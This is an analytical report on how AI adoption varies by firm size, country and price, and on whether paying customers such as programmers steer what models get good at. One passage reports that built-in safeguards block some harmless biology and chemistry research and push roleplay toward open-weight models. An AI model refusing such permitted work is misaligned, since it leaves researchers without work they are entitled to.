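In early 2026, the overall rate of AI use among firms stayed between 17 and 20 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate among firms with fewer than 20 workers hardly changed, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest that also gives rates of 39.7 percent for the information sector and 33.9 percent for finance and insurance. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the same Census Bureau survey, found rates of 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

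Part of the difference by firm size comes from how AI use is counted. A firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI, so a company with 300 employees has many more chances to qualify than one with three. Most firms that use AI also use it narrowly. In the supplement, 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer business functions.

Small firms that don't use AI are probably not held back by the price of a basic plan. Four $20-a-month subscriptions cost $960 a year, about half a percent of a $200,000 payroll. At a wage of $25 an hour, each subscription pays for itself if it saves 48 minutes of work a month. It seems more likely that these firms lack the time to experiment or have no one who knows where to start.

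Intensive use can be expensive for a small company. If a small software company gave four engineers coding agents at the $500 to $2,000 a month that Uber's engineers cost, it would spend between $24,000 and $96,000 a year. If the results were disappointing, Uber could absorb the expense, but the small company might have to lay someone off. The Census figures don't show how intensively firms use AI, because they count both a firm with one free account and a firm with thousands of agents as users.

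Heavy use of AI still appears to be rare. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and reported that 69 percent of firms used AI. That is much higher than the rate in the Census survey, which includes many tiny businesses. But the executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

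### Employees whose employer pays

Employees whose company supplies AI do not pay for it themselves, so workplace use offers a rough test of how much other barriers limit use. In August 2026, 49 percent of US employees told Gallup that their organization had integrated AI, but only 32 percent used it at least a few times a week. Even if all of these frequent users worked at organizations that had integrated AI, more than a third of employees there would use it less often or not at all. Some of those employees may not have access, however, because an organization may have bought AI for only one department.

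Use also varies with industry and manager support. Daily use is 44 percent in technology but between 8 and 17 percent in seven other industries. In organizations with AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently as other employees. Managers may encourage AI most in teams where it is already useful, so their support may not cause all of the difference. Only 26 percent of employees say their organization has communicated a clear plan for AI.

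Some employers forbid their staff to use frontier AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and early 2024 for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025). Many said that employers' restrictions and a need for training kept them from using ChatGPT. Such rules have probably loosened since, but a law firm or hospital with confidential records may still allow only one approved product. Lower prices would not help its staff use other products at work, even if they bought their own subscriptions.

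### Countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent, and the United States came 21st with 31.3 percent. A summary of the report, *17.8% of the world used AI in Q1 2026*, puts the share at 27.5 percent in the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South.

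Microsoft derives these figures from data its own software collects. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the data for how many people have devices and how much use is on phones. The adjustments must be large in countries where few people use a Windows computer. The figure for the United States is also well below survey estimates. The ranking of countries is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

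People in rich countries use AI more, and Misra and colleagues report a strong correlation between AI use and national income. But the United States is richer per person than most of the countries that rank above it in AI use, so income is only part of the explanation. The price of a subscription can't account for much of the gap between North and South either, because the measure counts free use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes a more basic obstacle, which is that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the electricity, internet connection or computing device that AI requires. If the same proportion holds for people of working age, about 36 percent of those who could use AI do so, and the rest don't, even though they could use it for free.

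Countries seem to differ more in how much people use AI than in how many people use it. Anthropic's Economic Index reported in September 2025 that a country with 1 percent higher income per person tended to use Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per person. Microsoft estimates that the share of people who use AI in the Global South is more than half the share in the Global North. The two measures cover different products and groupings of countries, and Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the contrast is only suggestive. But Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for earlier technologies.

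Price explains use far better at this second level. The table compares the annual cost of a $20-a-month plan and a $200-a-month plan with GDP per person in 2024, using rounded figures.

| Country | GDP per person | $20 a month | $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $85,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Brazil | $10,000 | 2.4% | 24% |
| India | $2,700 | 9% | 89% |
| Uganda | $1,000 | 24% | 240% |

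These percentages understate the burden for most people, because GDP includes income that households never receive, and the typical person earns less than the average. The UN's Broadband Commission set a target for basic internet service to cost less than 2 percent of average income. By that standard, an affordable AI plan would cost less than about $4.50 a month in India and $1.70 in Uganda.

The last column is closest to the cost of serious work with a frontier model. At API prices, $200 a month buys about 24 of the agent tasks priced earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, or roughly one every working day. An American professional can pay that out of a salary, but it would take 80 percent of the income of a Ugandan software developer earning three times the national average. An employer or a foreign client might pay instead, but an independent developer would have to use cheaper models.

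Language is a separate barrier that also raises the price. Models tend to perform worse in languages with little text to train on, and the software that divides text into tokens often produces more of them for the same passage in those languages. If a paragraph takes twice as many tokens in one language as in English, an API customer pays twice as much to process it. A subscriber whose plan limits computing power also reaches that limit sooner. Newer models have narrowed these gaps for widely spoken languages such as Hindi, but probably less for languages with few speakers.

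### Tests in which the price changed

Comparing rich and poor people can't isolate the effect of price, because the two groups also differ in education, jobs and connections. A better test would change only the price, and only for some people, but most real price changes don't meet both conditions.

Campus and national programs usually change more than the price of AI. In 2025 California State University gave its more than 460,000 students an education version of ChatGPT. It also offered training, and by licensing the tool it showed students that it approved of it. If students then used AI more, the free license would explain only part of the increase. The same is true of Estonia's school program. Students might also have been using the ordinary free version already, so a count of new accounts would exaggerate the change.

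India comes closer. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go there for 399 rupees a month (about $4.60), which was a fifth of the local price of Plus and almost exactly 2 percent of average income. OpenAI later said that its paying subscribers in India had more than doubled within a month. This is strong evidence that price had kept some people from paying. But OpenAI chose which figure to announce, and the figure doesn't show how many subscribers there were at the start. If 1 percent of Indian users had paid before, doubling that share would still leave 98 percent on the free plan.

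Price was not the only change in this case either. OpenAI began to accept payment through UPI, the instant payment system that Indians use for everyday purchases, which helped people without an international credit card. Go was also a new plan with fewer features than Plus. The result is some evidence of demand for more chat at a low price, but very little evidence of demand for a frontier model. Revenue may have fallen. If the existing subscribers all moved to Go and an equal number of new ones joined, OpenAI would have earned 40 percent of what it had before.

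That November, OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of Go. Around the same time, customers of the phone companies Jio and Airtel could get paid plans from Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, for free. With so many offers at once, it is hard to tell which of them raised use, or whether people who accepted one did more with AI than they had on a free plan.

The end of these offers may be more informative than the beginning. The first free years of Go were due to run out in November 2026. People who then start paying 399 rupees evidently find the plan worth that much and can afford it. For those who return to the basic free version, OpenAI could check how much they had used the plan. Those who used it every day were more likely stopped by the price than those who had hardly opened it since signing up.

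## Whether early customers decide what AI is used for

The programmers and large companies that use frontier models most may influence what the models become good at. If developers improve AI mainly for software companies, a later price cut will help schools or farms less, because the product will be suited to other work. But early customers do not always determine how a technology is used later. Households made social calls that telephone companies had discouraged, and hobbyists bought personal computers before most businesses did.

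### How early customers could steer a technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explain in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) why the first sectors to adopt a general-purpose technology matter. The technology does little until its users invent products and methods to go with it, as factory owners did for electric motors. Improving the technology makes these inventions more valuable, and the inventions in turn make further improvements more profitable. Other sectors also benefit from those improvements, but an inventor has no reason to take their gains into account.

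Suppose a developer can spend 60 on improving a model for programming only, or 100 on improving it for everyone. Software companies would pay an extra 80 for either improvement. Schools would pay 50 for the general improvement and gain 90 from it, but only if they also spend 30 on teaching tools. If the developer expects schools to build the tools, it expects to earn 30 from the general improvement and 20 from the programming one. Otherwise, it expects to lose 20 on the general improvement. Schools would be 10 better off with both the tools and the general improvement, but they won't build the tools unless they expect the improvement. Either outcome can therefore last, and early access for schools might decide which one occurs. If schools could build the tools quickly once a cheap model arrived, narrow access would only delay the tools.

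The price of access affects how much of this inventing happens. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that sells a model to a company that adapts it for users. A low fee encourages the company to adapt the model, and the experience it gains makes it less likely to switch to a rival later. The developer may therefore accept less revenue at first. In this theory, a subsidy can reduce how much the company adapts the model, because under some conditions the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

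Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, found in the 1970s that users, not manufacturers, had invented and first built about 80 percent of the important improvements to several kinds of scientific instrument. He calls people "lead users" if they have a need that others will have later and would gain a lot from meeting it now. Lead users often know things about their work that are hard to explain to a manufacturer, but they can invent only if they can get the product and change it. High prices could exclude lead users who have little money, and approval rules could exclude those without the backing of an organization.

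Sellers also improve what paying customers buy. Let *R* be the revenue that one unit of improvement at a task would bring in, and suppose that spending *x* on research produces *a* ln *x* units of improvement, so that returns diminish. The developer increases its spending until the last dollar brings in one dollar, which happens at

*x* = *aR*.

If programming has *R* = 8 and *a* = 3, and tutoring has *R* = 2 and *a* = 1, the developer spends 24 on programming and 2 on tutoring. The difference reflects both customers' money (*R*) and how well each task suits AI (*a*), and someone who saw only the spending could not tell how much came from each. The formula also assumes that progress at one task doesn't help with others. If a model that gets better at programming also gets better at tutoring, students benefit from improvements that software companies pay for.

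### What people and companies use AI for

People on personal ChatGPT plans use it mostly for practical guidance, seeking information and writing, and seldom for programming. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, and those three main uses made up nearly 80 percent of them. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of messages, according to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. About one message in ten involved tutoring.

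The same three uses still led a year later. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analyzing and finding images and other media was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8 percent of messages, after the company released a new image model in April 2026.

API customers program far more. The table compares ChatGPT with two products from Anthropic and with OpenRouter.

| Product | What the researchers counted | Programming | Another large use |
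|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans, to July 2025 | Messages | 4.2% | Tutoring, about 10% |
| Claude chat, November 2025 | Conversations | 34% | Education, 15% |
| Claude API, November 2025 | Requests | 46% | Office work, 13% |
| OpenRouter, late 2025 | Tokens | over 50% | – |
| OpenRouter, open-weight models only | Tokens | 15–20% | Roleplay, about 52% |

The two Claude rows come from a January report in which Anthropic (2026) matched each conversation to a US government list of occupational tasks. The list's "computer and mathematical" category is somewhat broader than programming. The most common task was fixing errors in software, which made up 6 percent of chat conversations and 10 percent of API requests.

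Programming's share of use looks larger when measured in tokens than in requests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones. At that ratio, half of all tokens would correspond to only 20 to 25 percent of requests. Even so, programming did grow, from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025.

Use differs more between ChatGPT and Claude chat than between Claude chat and Claude's API. Which customers a developer attracts may therefore matter more than whether they pay by the month or by the token. Part of the difference between ChatGPT and Claude chat may come from how uses were classified. The ChatGPT figures also leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use.

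API customers also delegate more. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use of its API as automation, meaning the model does a task with little human involvement, compared with about half of use on its chat service. A company that runs an automated task thousands of times a day is a more valuable customer than a person asking for a recipe, even if both are equally satisfied.

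### Whether revenue from coding agents directs the models

Coding agents already account for much of companies' AI use. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex generated 64 percent of the output tokens that OpenAI's enterprise customers used across Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. In May, Willison found that about 33 percent of OpenAI's job advertisements and 27 percent of Anthropic's were for selling to and supporting large companies. These advertisements are evidence of the companies' commercial priorities, but they provide little evidence of what researchers train the models to do.

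Anthropic's data suggest that programmers are especially important customers for its expensive models. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus, its strongest line of models on general sale during the study, handled 54 percent of sessions in Claude Code but 10 percent in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that chat users chose Opus for 34 percent of tasks that software developers do and 12 percent of tasks that tutors do. The share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points in chat and 2.8 in the API for every extra $10 an hour that people earn for a task. An AI company that wants more revenue from its best model therefore has good reason to improve it for well-paid work.

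But developers had other reasons to work on programming. OpenAI released its first Codex model in 2021, when it had little revenue from any product. Software can test code automatically, which gives developers a cheap way to train a model on its successes and failures. They also want models that speed up their own research. OpenAI says that Codex accounts for more than 85 percent of the output tokens its average employee generates, so the company would benefit from better coding agents even if it sold none.

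Work on coding agents may also help people who do not program. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that "there's very little that is specific to coding" in the agent, and that its training focuses on following instructions, understanding large amounts of data and deciding what to do next. He has an interest in selling Codex to other professions, but their use of it has grown quickly. According to OpenAI, the number of Codex users who are not developers rose 137-fold on individual accounts and 189-fold on company accounts between August 2025 and mid-2026, though growth this fast usually starts from a very small number.

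Revenue probably strengthened a priority that developers already had. It has more clearly influenced the products they build around the models and the customers they pursue. It is much harder to establish whether revenue made the models worse at other tasks than they would have been. An agent that can edit a program can probably also organize a charity's accounts, but it will not necessarily tutor students patiently.

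### Uses that sellers rule out

A developer can also prevent a use, however much a customer would pay. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar restriction. A university group that wants to train a small open model on Claude's answers may therefore need Anthropic's permission, even if it doesn't plan to sell anything. Safeguards against distillation can also interfere with legitimate research on how one model learns from another.

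Keeping a model closed prevents some AI research even when no contract forbids it. Researchers who want to trace how a model arrives at an answer need its parameters, or at least its internal calculations, and an API normally provides neither. They have to study open-weight models, obtain special access or work for the developer. Some questions about frontier models can therefore be studied mainly by the companies that sell them.

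Safeguards built into models to prevent misuse also block some harmless work in biology and chemistry. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that researchers in such fields have no adequate substitute for these models.

When a model blocks a use that a weaker model can handle, that use tends to move to other models. Games and roleplay made up 0.4 percent of ChatGPT messages, but roleplay, including interactive fiction, games and adult material, made up about half of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenRouter or the investment firm a16z, attribute this partly to open-weight models' looser content filters. Closed models' share of roleplay on OpenRouter fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent that autumn. Low prices probably also helped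 open-weight models, since a long story uses many tokens and earns the writer nothing.

### Research that depends on closed models

Dong and colleagues measured how much research on language processing depends on a few AI developers. They used an AI model to list every model used in each of 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026. A manual check of 100 papers found the list 94.6 percent accurate, and a second AI model agreed with the first on 96.7 percent of cases.

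Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 95 percent of them, Google's in 23 percent and Anthropic's in 16 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many papers used models from several companies. Dong and colleagues argue that much of what the field believes about language models in general may really be knowledge about OpenAI's products, including how they divide text into tokens and which requests they refuse.

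Since 2023, about 54 percent of papers have used at least one open-weight model, slightly more than the 48 percent that used a closed one, so the 95 percent figure doesn't mean that OpenAI dominates the whole field. Language researchers also have a reason to use well-known commercial models, since they often study the models themselves. A historian who uses AI to read old letters might depend on a single supplier more or less than a language researcher does.

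Closed models do not stay available for long. By June 2026, 71.6 percent of the papers that used closed models had used at least one version that its developer had since withdrawn or scheduled for retirement, and about a third had used one that was already shut down. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models were still available, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Dong and colleagues had to estimate these numbers because only 14 percent of mentions specified the exact version.

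Once a supplier withdraws the model used in a published experiment, other teams can repeat the experiment only with a different model. If they get a different answer, they can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the models differ. Dong and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the model's original outputs or repeat the work on a named open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw from people who have a copy.

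Dong and colleagues warn that one pricing decision could affect many studies at once, but did not measure this effect. Sending a model 100 million tokens of input text costs $250 with GPT-5.4 and $500 with GPT-5.5. Researchers can avoid the increase while the older model remains available. Once OpenAI withdraws it, anyone repeating the study must use a newer model, which could cost more or, like GPT-6 Luna at $10, much less. A higher price would probably lead a poorly funded team to use a smaller sample or drop the experiment.

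Open-weight models are not always the easier choice for researchers with little money. Dong and colleagues found that open-weight models appeared in a larger share of papers in countries with higher income per person. The link with income was weaker for closed models. A likely reason is that large open-weight models need expensive hardware.

### Experiments with free and open models

Most ChatGPT users have free plans, so paying customers are far from the only people experimenting with AI. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who had been using a personal plan for six months had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. This count includes every kind of task a user has ever tried, so it can't fall, and doubling it takes some exploration, but not much. For example, someone who tried five kinds of task in the first month would double their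 total by trying one new kind in each of the next five months.

Small developers can build on an API without persuading its owner that their idea is good. Between November 2025 and February 2026, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of Anthropic's API use: finding and contacting sales prospects, and monitoring markets for traders. Both are ordinary commercial uses, as expected when every request costs money. Claude Code users are more adventurous on weekends, when they work less on databases and company systems and more on games, trading programs and their own agents.

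Open-weight models allow more radical changes, because their users can alter the parameters. Developers publish such models on Hugging Face, a website that had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Between 180 and 210 new derivatives appeared every day in the first seven months of 2026, which amounts to at least a quarter of the total.

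Alibaba's own count, reported by Fortune (2026), is higher, at more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes models published elsewhere. Neither number measures new uses. Many derivatives are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, which widens access to existing uses, and others are abandoned experiments. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that only 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on Hugging Face had at least 200 downloads. If the same proportion applied to Qwen's derivatives on Hugging Face, about 69,000 would reach that threshold. Fewer than 3,000 models accounted for half of all downloads.

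Even 69,000 is a large number of attempts. Under von Hippel's theory, most of them can fail, because one lead user with an unusual need can invent something that millions later want. The number of derivatives is good evidence that many people can modify a capable model. Researchers would have to track who adopted some of these models to learn whether the people modifying them have found important new uses.

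### Whether new uses can start on cheap models

Someone looking for a new use has to pay for many failures. If one idea in 50 works and each trial costs as much as the agent task priced earlier, the average cost of a success is $420 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $9 on GPT-6 Luna. Even if half of the ideas that work on Fable fail on Luna, a success on Luna costs only $18. People with cheap models can therefore try more ideas for the same money, and there are many more such people.

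Having many people use cheap models does not help them discover a use if those models cannot do the job at all. Someone who asks a weak model to run a small business for a week and sees it fail on the first day may reasonably conclude that AI can't do this, while someone with a frontier model might discover that it can. Frontier users will probably be first to find uses that depend on long, difficult work. Users of any model could be first to find uses that depend mostly on an unusual need, a rare language or a new way of combining simple steps.

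Researchers already do a lot with small models. In the papers that Dong and colleagues studied, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home graphics card. Many of these papers were about language models, so small models may not work as well for research in medicine or farming.

Early access also gives people practice. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations more often than newer users. The difference was about four percentage points when it compared similar tasks, models and countries. Claude itself judged whether conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results had probably stopped using it. But if practice explains even part of the difference, people who start later on a better model will need time to catch up.

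Statistics on AI use could easily miss a new use. Anthropic reported that almost all the tasks it observed in February 2026 had already appeared in its earlier data, but it had sorted them using a list of tasks from existing jobs. A new use could therefore be counted as an old task, just as someone using a similar list from 1978 would have classified the first spreadsheet as bookkeeping.

### How to tell customers' influence from AI's strengths

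Programming is a poor test of whether customers decide what AI is used for, because companies pay a lot for it and software can also check the results. Tasks with only one of these features are more informative.

| Task | Can software check the result? | Do customers pay much? | Expected progress if revenue decides | Expected progress if ease of training decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Often | Yes | Fast | Fast |
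| Pure mathematics | Often | No | Slow | Fast |
| Legal negotiation | Rarely | Yes | Fast | Slow |
| Comforting a lonely person | No | Little | Slow | Slow |

The cost of reaching a given score on mathematics tests has fallen very quickly, although few customers pay for mathematics. This supports the view that AI improves faster at some tasks because they suit it better, but developers also value the prestige of solving hard problems, and skills learned from programming may carry over to mathematics. Rapid progress in legal negotiation would be better evidence of customers' influence, as long as models had improved less at similar tasks that nobody pays for.

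A change in who pays would be another test. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that people were using consumer ChatGPT more for personal tasks and less for work, which could help OpenAI's advertising business. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude. If advertising became a large part of OpenAI's revenue and its models then improved at shopping advice faster than Anthropic's, relative to their progress on other tasks, advertisers' money would be the likely reason. The difference could not be explained by how well shopping advice suits AI, since that is the same for both companies.

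Researchers could test the effect of access more directly by giving frontier models to randomly chosen teachers, farmers and small charities for a year, while similar groups kept their free plans. If the first group invented uses that others copied and developers then improved, narrow access would have been holding those uses back. If both groups mostly wrote letters and looked things up, price would matter less for discovery than critics of the pricing fear. Participants would have to describe what they did in their own words, since a list of known tasks would miss new uses.
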